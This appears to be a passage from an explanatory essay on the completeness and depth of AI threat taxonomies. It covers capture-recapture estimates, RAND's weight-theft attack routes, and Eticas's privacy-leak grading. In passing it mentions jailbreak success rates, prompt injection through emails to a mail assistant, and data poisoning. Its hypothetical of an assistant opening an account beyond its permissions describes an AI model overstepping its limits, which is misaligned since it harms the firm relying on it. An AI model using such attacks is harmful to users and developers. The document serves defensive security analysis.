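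People outside the field sometimes comment, but their concerns may not look like list entries. One reader of Dai's list imagined that the US central bank might consult an AI on interest rates, then gradually stop checking its work or understanding the theory behind it. The comment describes a believable way for an institution to lose control, but it did not lead to a separate entry. An editor could have asked whether the existing entry on gradual loss of influence covered it.

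Like OWASP's voters, the people who do speak up may concentrate on whatever has been in the news. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared two American newspapers' coverage of 41 causes of death with people's estimates of how common those causes were. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People's estimates rose with the number of deaths the newspapers reported (a correlation of about 0.70), and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. They warn that influence could run either way, since the press may write about what readers already fear. Whichever way it runs, 50 comments about one famous attack don't show that it is the most important threat missing from a taxonomy.

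### Asking better questions

Slovic and colleagues also list six ways in which experts overlook or misjudge the routes to a disaster. None concerns AI, but each can prompt a question about the mail assistant:

| What experts tend to miss | Their example | A question about the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island misread the reactor's problems | What if the owner approves messages without reading them? |
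| Limits of current knowledge | DDT came into wide use before scientists considered its side effects | Which defences assume that an attack is too difficult today? |
| How the whole system behaves | Loss of pressure in the DC-10's cargo hold could destroy vital controls | Could a fault in the document store disable the approval step? |
| Slow, cumulative harm | The effects of acid rain took a long time to discover | Could many harmless-looking questions reveal a client's whole file? |
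| Reactions to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains | Will staff give the assistant more sensitive files because it has a filter? |
| One cause that disables several defences | One fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Could the same text fool both the model and the filter that checks it? |

Questions like these direct the reader's attention back to the missing branches. They also reflect the ideas of whoever wrote them, so critics should first have a chance to list threats without prompts.

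The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Publish the scope before asking for comments. State which systems, attackers and harms the list covers, how finely it divides them, and whether entries may overlap.
2. Ask people in different positions for independent lists. For the mail assistant, they might include the administrator, a security tester, the supplier's engineer and the receptionist who hears the complaints.
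3. Show them the draft and ask for omissions, duplicates and unclear wording. Tell them that it is incomplete.
4. Ask about specific areas, using questions like those in the table.
5. Log every suggestion with its source, any interest the source has, the decision and the reason.
6. Name an editor and a date for the next review.

Some steps have stronger support than others. The fault-tree experiment supports using independent lists and specific questions, but only indirectly, because the participants' task wasn't to find threats. The evidence for the last two steps is mainly what happened to Dai's list. None of these studies tested the procedure as a whole.

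Having people write independent lists takes the most time. If four people each spend two hours on a list and an editor spends four hours merging them, the firm has spent 12 hours before anyone comments on the draft. A small team could ask two people instead of four, ideally with very different jobs.

Logging takes much less work, and a few standard reasons will cover most rejections: an entry already includes the threat, the threat is out of scope, the suggestion doesn't describe a specific threat, or the evidence is too weak. When giving the first reason, the editor should name the entry so the critic can check whether it covers the threat. If three people independently suggest a threat that the editor marks "already included", readers evidently can't find the entry, and it needs a clearer name or its own heading. Suggestions marked "out of scope" are worth rereading when the product changes,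 because a rejected threat involving calendar invitations could become relevant if the firm later connects the assistant to a calendar.

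## Can the number of missing threats be estimated?

If two people list threats without seeing each other's work, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many threats both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If most of the second batch already have marks, the first catch must have included most of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, depends on the two catches being independent, which is a problem for AI threat lists because their compilers read each other's work.

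### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose the law firm's administrator lists 30 threats to the mail assistant, a security tester lists 24, and 18 threats are on both lists. The administrator named 18 of the tester's 24 threats, or 75%. If the administrator also named 75% of all the threats, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. Together the lists hold 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different threats, so about 4 are missing from both. In general, the estimated total is *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of threats they share.

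El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula from a table with one empty cell:

| | Tester named it | Tester didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator named it | 18 | 12 |
| Administrator didn't | 6 | ? |

If the two people worked independently, the ratio between the columns should be the same in both rows. In the top row it is 18 to 12, or 3 to 2, so the empty cell should hold 4.

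With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even if everything else is right. A correction for small samples by the statistician Douglas Chapman gives 39.8 instead of 40, with a standard error of about 2.8. The lists could be missing anywhere from zero to nine threats.

Other conditions matter more. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used two databases to estimate how many hospital patients had kidney damage from medicines, lists six conditions. Among them are that the cases shared by both sources are correctly identified, the population doesn't change, every case has the same chance of being captured, and the sources are independent. The table below shows what can go wrong with threat lists. The true number of threats is 40 in every row.

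| What happened | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compilers worked independently | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| The second compiler copied five entries | 30 | 24 | 23 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Both compilers mostly named famous threats | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| An analyst overlooked three matches | 30 | 24 | 15 | 48 | 9 | 4 |

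In the second row, the second compiler replaced five original entries with five copied from the first list. The combined lists now hold only 31 threats, so nine are missing instead of four. But the formula gives 30 × 24 / 23 ≈ 31, which implies that almost none are missing. If the second compiler had kept the original entries and added the copied ones, the lists would still hold 36 threats, but the estimate would fall to about 38, and the apparent gap would shrink from four to two.

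The compilers in the third row copied nothing, but half of the 40 threats are famous. Each compiler has a 90% chance of naming each famous threat and a 10% chance of naming each of the others. The lists overlap because both compilers tend to name the same 20 famous threats, so the estimate leaves out almost all of the other 20.

In the fourth row, the estimate is instead too high because the compilers used different names for three of the threats, and the analyst counted each name as a separate threat. The estimate would also be too high if compilers deliberately left out threats that another list covers.

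### Borrowed entries

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) studied the same problem in medical records. If a probation office refers a drug user to a clinic, that person appears in both sets of records, but the second appearance reveals nothing about how many drug users there are. Jones and colleagues call such people "precaptured" and compare this to setting aside some fish from one net and counting them again in the next catch.

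To measure the effect, they simulated a population of 200,000 people and three sources of records. One source referred 20% of its people to the third, and the other referred 30%. The records contained 113,405 people. A calculation that treated the sources as independent estimated the total population at 154,400, which accounted for fewer than half of the 86,595 people missing from the records.

Threat lists are open to the same error. If prompt injection appears on five lists, the formula treats it the same way whether five teams identified it separately or one team identified it and the other four copied it.

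Adding a third list doesn't necessarily help. Three lists divide the known threats into seven groups, according to which lists each threat is on. A model that allows for every possible link between the lists has eight unknowns, so the analyst has to assume something that the data can't confirm. Jones and colleagues used three lists to estimate the number of problem drug users in England, with 192,551 people identified from treatment, arrest and probation records. Four models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals of about 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible, but it couldn't be ruled out from the records alone.

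Jones and colleagues recommend choosing sources with few links to one another, or recording referrals so that analysts can remove them before calculating. Compilers of threat lists could do the same by marking each borrowed entry with its origin. This would work for direct copying, but not for ideas that a compiler picked up years ago and no longer associates with a source.

The formula can be checked against the fake bank's known total of 63 vulnerabilities, using the two sets of threats that ThreMoLIA produced, although Adamov and colleagues didn't make this calculation. The sets covered 54 and 52 of the vulnerabilities, and 58 together, so they shared 48. The formula gives 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that the two sets together missed almost nothing, but they missed five. This is hardly surprising, because both sets came from the same tool, but a team that asked one language model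 for threats twice might easily underestimate the number missing in the same way.

### Counting the rare types

Another approach needs only one collection of records that shows how often each type of threat occurs. Suppose a supplier of mail assistants has *n* = 200 incident records covering *S* = 50 types of threat. Of these types, *f*₁ = 12 occur once and *f*₂ = 8 occur twice.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next record will be of a new type is *f*₁/*n* = 12/200 = 6%. If one record is removed from the collection at random, the chance that its type doesn't occur among the other 199 is exactly 12 in 200. The next record should be about as likely to be of a new type, if it comes from the same process as the others. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma codes.

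If many types have turned up only once (*f*₁) and few have turned up twice (*f*₂), others probably haven't turned up at all. Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses these counts and the number of types seen so far (*S*) to estimate the total as *S* + *f*₁²/(2 × *f*₂). Here the estimate is 50 + 144/16 = 59, so an estimated nine types are missing. The result is best treated as a minimum, because extremely rare types may not affect either count.

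The two estimates differ because one counts records and the other counts types. About 94% of future records should fit a known type, but the supplier knows only about 85% of the types (50 of an estimated 59). The nine missing types share the other 6% of records, so each accounts for about one record in 150 on average. A rare threat can still do serious harm if it happens once, as when a supplier loses its model weights.

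Both figures also depend on how finely the supplier divides its types. Suppose an analyst decides that four of the types seen twice are really eight types, each seen once. Then *S* = 54, *f*₁ = 20 and *f*₂ = 4. Good-Turing rises from 6% to 10%, and Chao1 rises from 59 to 104. Reclassifying eight of the 200 records has raised the estimated number of missing types from 9 to 50. The problem with levels of description that Bishop and Bailey describe therefore affects these estimates much more than an ordinary count.

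Good-Turing is better suited to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it a stream of generated inputs. *STADS* treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a chance to discover one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because it covers new species of every kind and an error would be one of them. The limit applies only to inputs from that fuzzer and errors it can detect. Incident records are much less orderly, because one attack may produce several reports and many attacks produce none.

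Saturation is a cruder version of the same evidence. If the last 50 records contained nothing new, the chance of a new type per record could still be almost 6%, because at that rate 50 consecutive records would contain nothing new about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive records with nothing new. Even a long run is weak evidence about other kinds of source. A team that has exhausted academic papers may still learn of a new type of threat from the first repair engineer it interviews.

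### What happened when researchers knew the answer

Software inspections provide a better test of capture-recapture than threat lists do, because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and each one's findings count as a capture. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals had inspected requirements for a cash machine (29 defects in 17 pages), a parking garage (27 defects in 16 pages) and ground software for satellites. The researchers formed every possible team from the people who had read each document, then compared the estimates from several versions of capture-recapture with the known totals.

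The typical estimate was too low. No version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best of the more stable versions still had a median error of more than 27%. With four or more, the versions that worked best had a median error of 5% to 16%. These versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others, which is the problem in the third row of the table of 40 threats. Versions based on Chao's work came closest on average but occasionally produced enormous overestimates. One failed about 5% of the time with five inspectors because its formula divides by the number of defects found by exactly two inspectors, which was zero in those cases. Chao1 fails in the same way if *f*₂ is zero.

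A 16% error in the estimated total can mean a large error in the number of defects left to find. Suppose a document has 30 defects and the team has found 24. If the estimate is 16% too low, it puts the total at about 25, so the team would expect to find one more defect when six remain.

Other researchers also found underestimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute them to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to correct new estimates using the errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which its data confirmed.

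An inaccurate estimate can still support a good decision. In an example from El-Emam and Laitenberger, inspectors have found 20 of a document's 30 defects, and their organization requires at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so they appear to have found 83% instead of 67%. Both figures meet the requirement, so the document correctly passes. El-Emam and Laitenberger also simulated 48 situations with two inspectors, 1,000 times each. Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection, and it did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

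A team with two threat lists could use the estimate in a similar way. Copying and shared attention to famous threats both increase the overlap between the lists, which shrinks the estimated gap. If the estimated gap is still large after the team has checked for missed matches and differences in scope, the team should take it seriously. A small estimated gap is much weaker evidence, because copying could have produced it.

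None of these studies estimated the number of threats to AI systems, so their error rates may not apply to such estimates. The closest software study is probably *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which treats successive samples of bug reports from the public as captures. But its reports concern one piece of software, whereas two threat lists may cover different kinds of system.

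Researchers could also use known items to estimate what a literature search has missed. Briand and colleagues describe an early method by Harlan Mills, who added artificial defects to software and used the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. The MIT repository team's four key papers could be used the same way. The reviewers had found three of the four when they met their other stopping conditions, which suggests they had found about 75% of the relevant papers. Four is a small sample, though, and well-known papers are probably easier to find than the rest. Critics similarly objected that Mills's artificial defects could be easier to find than real ones.

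### What a score of 0.93 measures

Some authors report a completeness score for their own taxonomy instead of estimating what is missing. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reviews 45 sources and collects 24 attack variants in 13 classes. The resulting threat model has a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.

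To calculate the score, Karagjaur looked for the threat model's seven system assets in the code and documentation of a real model, Mistral Small 3.1. The assets include the input interface, the model itself and the hardware that runs it. Each asset scored 1 if it was present, 0.5 if it was partly present and 0 if it was absent. Six scored 1. The training system scored 0.5 because Mistral documents how to fine-tune the model but not how the company trained it. The overall score is 6.5/7 ≈ 0.93.

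The score therefore measures how much of the threat model appears in Mistral's product. Finding gaps would instead require listing the product's components and checking whether the threat model includes them. Removing the training system from the threat model would raise the score to 6/6, or 1. Adding an asset that Mistral Small lacks, such as the law firm's document store, would lower it to 6.5/8 ≈ 0.81, even though the threat model would cover more. The calculation doesn't use the 24 attacks, so deleting half of them would leave the score at 0.93.

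Karagjaur acknowledges that scoring one's own work may introduce bias and that the metric may oversimplify. The thesis also tested 73 jailbreak prompts, of which 57 (78%) produced harmful output without Mistral's optional safeguard and 51 (70%) with it. This is good evidence that jailbreaks belong on the list, but it doesn't show what the list is missing.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides threats into nine domains and 53 sub-threats (52 according to one passage). Huwyler reviewed 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and reports that all of them fit the taxonomy. This is a fairer test than Karagjaur's because the incidents came from outside the taxonomy and any of them could have failed to fit.

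The test is easy to pass, though. The domain "Misuse" covers the use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, and 81 of the incidents (61%) fall under it. Another 36 fall under "Unreliable Outputs". Huwyler doesn't report how many incidents matched one of the 53 sub-threats or whether anyone else checked the classification. The paper's subtitle includes agentic AI, but none of the sub-threats covers an agent that exceeds its permissions. If the mail assistant opened an account it wasn't allowed to access, a coder could classify the incident under "Misuse" and keep the score at 100%, even though no specific entry covers it.

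The paper also describes its evidence inconsistently. In the methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and bias are the most common failures. In the results section, the incidents date from May to November 2025, misuse is the most common, and the count for bias is low. The paper gives counts for three domains, which add up to 124 and leave nine incidents for the other six.

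Even if the 133 incidents were a random sample and Huwyler classified them all correctly, up to about 2% of similar incidents might fit no domain. A count of incidents for each sub-threat would be more useful than the 100% figure, because readers could see how many sub-threats occurred only once and calculate the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates themselves.

### Threats that no sample contains

All these estimates cover only threats that could have appeared in the lists or records. Briand and colleagues can assume that the number of defects is fixed because every inspector reads the same document. But a threat that depends on a product nobody has built yet could not have appeared in last year's lists. The estimate of 40 threats to the mail assistant would no longer apply once the firm connected the assistant to a calendar.

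Attackers create a different problem because they can choose their next attack based on what defenders already know. Suppose the supplier's 200 records represent all attempted attacks, and the supplier learns to block 95% of attempts of the 50 known types but none of the others. The Good-Turing estimate is that about 940 of the next 1,000 attempts will be of known types and 60 will be of new ones. The supplier lets through 47 of the 940 and all 60 of the new ones, so 56% of successful attacks are of types missing from its list, even if attackers don't change their behaviour. If they find out which types the supplier blocks and stop trying them, new types will also make up more than 6% of attempts, and the old records will no longer be a reliable basis for estimating future attacks.

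## What does a longer list cost in depth?

Analysing a threat takes far longer than adding it to a list, because somebody has to work out how the attack would proceed against a particular system, what it depends on and what would stop it. A team with a fixed number of hours therefore has less time for each threat as its list grows.

### Dividing 860 hours

An analyst who spent thirty minutes on each of the 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository would need 862.5 hours, or more than 21 forty-hour weeks. The same hours would give ten entries about 86 hours each. In half an hour, an analyst can read an entry and decide whether it applies to a product, but can hardly test anything.

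The table divides the same budget among lists of several lengths. The repository has 24 subdomains, and the lists of 38 and 70 entries appear later in this section.

| Entries | Hours for each | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.3 | 45 |
| 24 | 35.9 | 276 |
| 38 | 22.7 | 703 |
| 70 | 12.3 | 2,415 |
| 1,725 | 0.5 | 1,486,950 |

Pairs of entries matter because attackers combine methods. A list of *n* entries has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its length halves the time available for each entry and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At one minute per pair, ten entries take 45 minutes, while the 1,725 entries take about 24,800 hours, which is more than 12 years of full-time work.

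These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same risk, so a team would merge them first. Most pairs of entries are unrelated, and no sensible team would divide its time equally across the list. But merging, discarding and setting priorities also take time, and they take longer when the list is longer.

### One subdomain or 38 routes

Broad lists usually record less about each entry. The MIT repository puts attacks on AI systems in one of its 24 subdomains and doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that sorts incidents with the MIT taxonomies but takes its severity ratings from a separate scale. In *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from news reports, 9.09% of classified incidents fall under the subdomain for attacks on AI systems, which covers both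 stealing a model and planting instructions in an email.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers a single asset, the weights of an advanced AI model. It lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal them, in nine categories. The vectors range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND, a non-profit research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, and scored how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is comparable to 1,000 experts with years to spend and up to $1 billion.

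That makes 38 × 5 = 190 scores, each from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Scoring the whole MIT repository the same way would take 8,625.

The scores affect which protections a company adopts first. RAND defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and placed a protection at the lowest level where the attack it prevents scores above 1. If an attack scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4, for example, the protection against it would start at level 4. Eight of the 38 attack routes were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company worried only about criminals and its own employees could reasonably leave those eight until later.

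The scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on a minority of the routes and RAND's figures are rough summaries of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the scores are least certain for the strongest attackers.

RAND's narrow scope also has drawbacks. It left out data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't make a computer run code, because they were less likely to help someone steal weights. The list would be of little use to the law firm, which rents its model. RAND also scored the routes separately and left explicit analysis of how attackers combine them outside the chapter's scope. Cutting the list to 38 made it possible to examine each route closely, but even 38 routes form 703 possible pairs.

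### What followed RAND's report

In *The AI Security Landscape*, an undated talk, Lahav and Nevo counted 167 recommended security measures in the report, which they had helped write. They said companies had not done enough about its warnings, and gave two examples. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Meta had announced a critical flaw in its Llama software that could let outsiders run code on the server holding the weights. Both examples fit entries on the list. Two examples picked by people who helped write the report can't show how much it covers, and the first was only an accusation. Still, the entries were specific enough for readers to recognize the events.

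RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a different asset, the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve AI systems. It listed 44 routes to that asset. The team consulted 20 experts, took most of the routes from the earlier report and marked six as new.

The list grew from 38 entries in 2024 to 44, with six marked as new, but more than those six entries changed. Judging by the headings, about 30 of the 44 match an entry from 2024. Eight more, such as seduction and leaks through coding assistants, are neither marked as new nor obviously in the old list. About eight of the old headings, including password cracking and distillation, have no clear counterpart in the new one. Some of these changes may only be splits, merges or renamings.

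The new routes were added mostly because people can tell each other a technique. The weights of an advanced model may fill terabytes, but an employee can reveal an important idea in a casual conversation. Data poisoning, which RAND excluded in 2024, also returned in a limited form, because an attacker might poison training data to make a model later leak its developer's secrets. The list for one asset, though thorough, needed considerable revision before it suited a closely related one.

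### When is another entry worth more than another hour?

A threat that isn't on the list gets no test, no budget and nobody responsible for it. Attackers need only one unguarded route, so excellent protection against software flaws won't stop one who bribes an employee. That is a good argument for listing many routes even within a narrow scope, as RAND does with its 38. Half an hour can also be enough, since an analyst might need only a few minutes to discover that the mail assistant sends messages without anyone's approval, and the firm could fix that the same day.

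An entry that says only "data leakage" doesn't help a firm decide anything, because the firm already knows that leaks are bad. The firm can act on an entry that gives a mechanism (instructions in a stranger's message), a condition (the AI assistant can send files without approval) and a countermeasure (requiring approval). Similarly, an office manager can't act on "physical attack", but RAND's observation that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device is a reason to check where the office's cables come from.

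Whether breadth or depth matters more depends partly on how much work a threat needs before any of it is useful. A team might have 100 hours to address 20 equally harmful threats. If each needs five hours, a team that lists all 20 can deal with all of them, while a team that lists ten leaves the other ten unaddressed. If each needs ten hours and the first nine achieve nothing, a team that splits its time equally across all 20 deals with none, while a team that lists ten deals with ten. Real threats vary, so a team should find the quick fixes across a long list before choosing where to spend its remaining time.

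### From a name to a measurement

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that almost all taxonomies of AI risk only list risks. They say that naming a risk is easy, and that the hard part of an audit is turning it into a test, a measurement and a grade that stands up to scrutiny.

They work through one risk, leaks of personal data, and separate it from the mechanisms that produce it. In "disclosure", someone puts personal data into the text a model is working with, and the model later reveals it to another person. They took published results for an early version of GPT-4 and graded how often it revealed email addresses:

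| Examples of such a leak in the prompt | Trials in which the model revealed the address | Severity, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The worst result sets the grade, which here is E, the lowest. The three rates average 45%, but reporting only the average would hide the most useful finding, which is that the model refused until somebody applied slight pressure.

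The thresholds also depend on the mechanism. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% for disclosure and 30% for memorization, in which a model reveals personal data from its training. The threshold for memorization is lower because the user may not know that the model holds the data. A tester using a catalogue with a single entry for "privacy leaks" would have no reason to treat the two differently.

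Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in persuading readers that a catalogue isn't enough. Their main claim is easy to check, since anyone can look through a taxonomy for tests and thresholds. There is less evidence that their method works. The test results came from a public benchmark rather than a live audit, and the company describes its severity thresholds as a first attempt. It has run the full process on selected privacy and bias risks, but not on any in its security category. It also keeps most of its other mechanisms and all its other thresholds private, so outsiders can't judge them.

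Measurement has gaps too, because nobody can test a mechanism that nobody has named. Even a named mechanism may have no test. Eticas lists a third mechanism, contamination between customers, but can't test for it yet. A law firm that shares a supplier with rival firms might care about that mechanism most. Including it in the taxonomy at least shows that a test is missing.

### Do more categories mean less agreement?

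Long lists can also be harder to use consistently. If two people file the same incident under different entries, a team may spend its 86 hours on the wrong entry.

Raw percentage agreement makes short lists look more reliable than they are, because coders agree by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two coders agree on 80% of incidents. With two equally common categories, chance would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.60. With 24 such categories, chance would produce about 4%, so κ is 0.79.

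The fairest comparison keeps the cases and coders the same and changes only the categories. Two studies outside AI security did this. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), professional lexicographers matched words to dictionary senses. Merging similar senses cut the average number of options from 7.7 to 4.2 and raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.43 to 0.60. In *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025), agreement (κ) also rose when researchers merged categories, though it remained poor for one group of reviews.

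Studies of AI failures show a less regular pattern. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified breakdowns in services that run AI models, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) failures of measurement in AI systems. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classified mistakes by models that grade agents. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used language models as coders. Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared two expert reviewers.

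| Study | What coders had to choose | Options | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 4 | 31 | 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Type of failure | 6 | 20 | 1.00 |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Cause of the mistake | 7 | 30 | 0.96 |
| *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* | Type of defect | 7 | 18 | 0.80 |
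| *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* | Severity | Scale | 18 | 0.46 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | Several | 150 | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Worst-case flag | 2 | 150 | 0.58 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | Scale | 10 | 0.31 |

(The 0.73 is Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.)

The number of options doesn't explain these results, because the question with only two answers had lower agreement than any question about types or causes. It concerned harm that might have occurred but that the reports couldn't confirm, so coders had to speculate. Rating severity also requires a judgement that the facts may not settle. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* attributes its high agreement to categories that describe concrete, observable behaviour. The results in *ATBench* (2026) are consistent with this. Its three annotators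 matched the final labels about 85% of the time for the source of a risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time for how the agent failed.

Most of the samples are very small, and the perfect score comes from one outside annotator whose own work the study cites. None of the lists in the table comes close to hundreds of entries. The MIT pilot included the repository's 24 subdomains, but ten incidents with one final label each can test at most ten of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that overlapping categories also cause disagreement.

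Merging categories until coders agree would be a poor solution. Two coders who disagree about whether an incident is prompt injection or excessive access will agree perfectly if both categories become "security problem", but the firm will no longer know what to fix.

### Lists with more than one depth

A layered list lets readers choose how much detail they see. ATT&CK has tactics, techniques and sub-techniques, and Eticas has 10 categories, 21 groups and 70 subcategories. Eticas splits a subcategory if testing it would take two different methods, and merges two that auditors would always test together. This gives compilers a practical way to choose a level of description, which is Bishop and Bailey's problem, although a new testing method could change the boundaries between subcategories. Audits typically use 10 to 30 subcategories, so the budget above would allow 29 to 86 hours for each.

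The layers help only with threats that someone has put in them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they prioritized ease of use over exhaustive coverage, and that the most developed categories are the ones they repeatedly had to test in audits. A threat that their clients never faced may have a thin entry or none. They have also published only 32 of the 70 subcategories, so outsiders can't check the rest for gaps.

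Another option is to index every threat briefly and cover a selected few in detail. A team could spend five minutes on each of the 1,725 entries, which would take 144 hours and leave 719, enough for almost 24 hours on each of 30 entries. The law firm could do the same in a forty-hour week. Ten minutes on each of the 29 cells from its diagram would take just under five hours, leaving seven hours for each of five threats.

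This makes the first pass less accurate. A serious threat that can't be recognized in five minutes stays in the index with little more than a name. The choice of threats for the 24-hour analyses also depends on whether the team relies on experts or incident records. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared OWASP's expert ranking with a ranking from incident records and found a weighted κ of only 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The agreement could be no better than chance, so the team might choose quite different threats depending on which ranking it used.

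Language models could reduce the human work needed for a first pass at classifying incidents. In the MIT pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five classification tasks. But the researchers had refined its instructions using the same ten incidents, and the human agreement on severity was only 0.31, a low standard to match. Classifying an incident is also much easier than working out how to prevent similar ones.

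Published selection rules let readers see why an entry is missing. RAND included an attack route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that had no public evidence. The second rule allows threats that haven't happened yet. The third allows attacks that aren't publicly known, but readers have to trust experts whose evidence they can't see. The 2026 report also required each route to need its own security measures. This prevents near-duplicates, but two attacks that share a defence today may need separate ones later, and the list would then have only one entry for both.

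All these choices become outdated, so a list also needs dated reviews. Eticas records the edition behind each audit and keeps the identifiers of retired entries working, so a reader can trace an old grade after a risk changes its name. Detailed lists take more work to review. Checking whether 38 headings still make sense might take an afternoon, while updating RAND's 190 scores would mean going back to the experts. A team can save time by reviewing only the entries it knows have changed, but it may then miss an attack that has become cheaper. If the team reviews the list every January, a threat that appears in February could go without an entry for eleven months unless someone has the authority to add it sooner.
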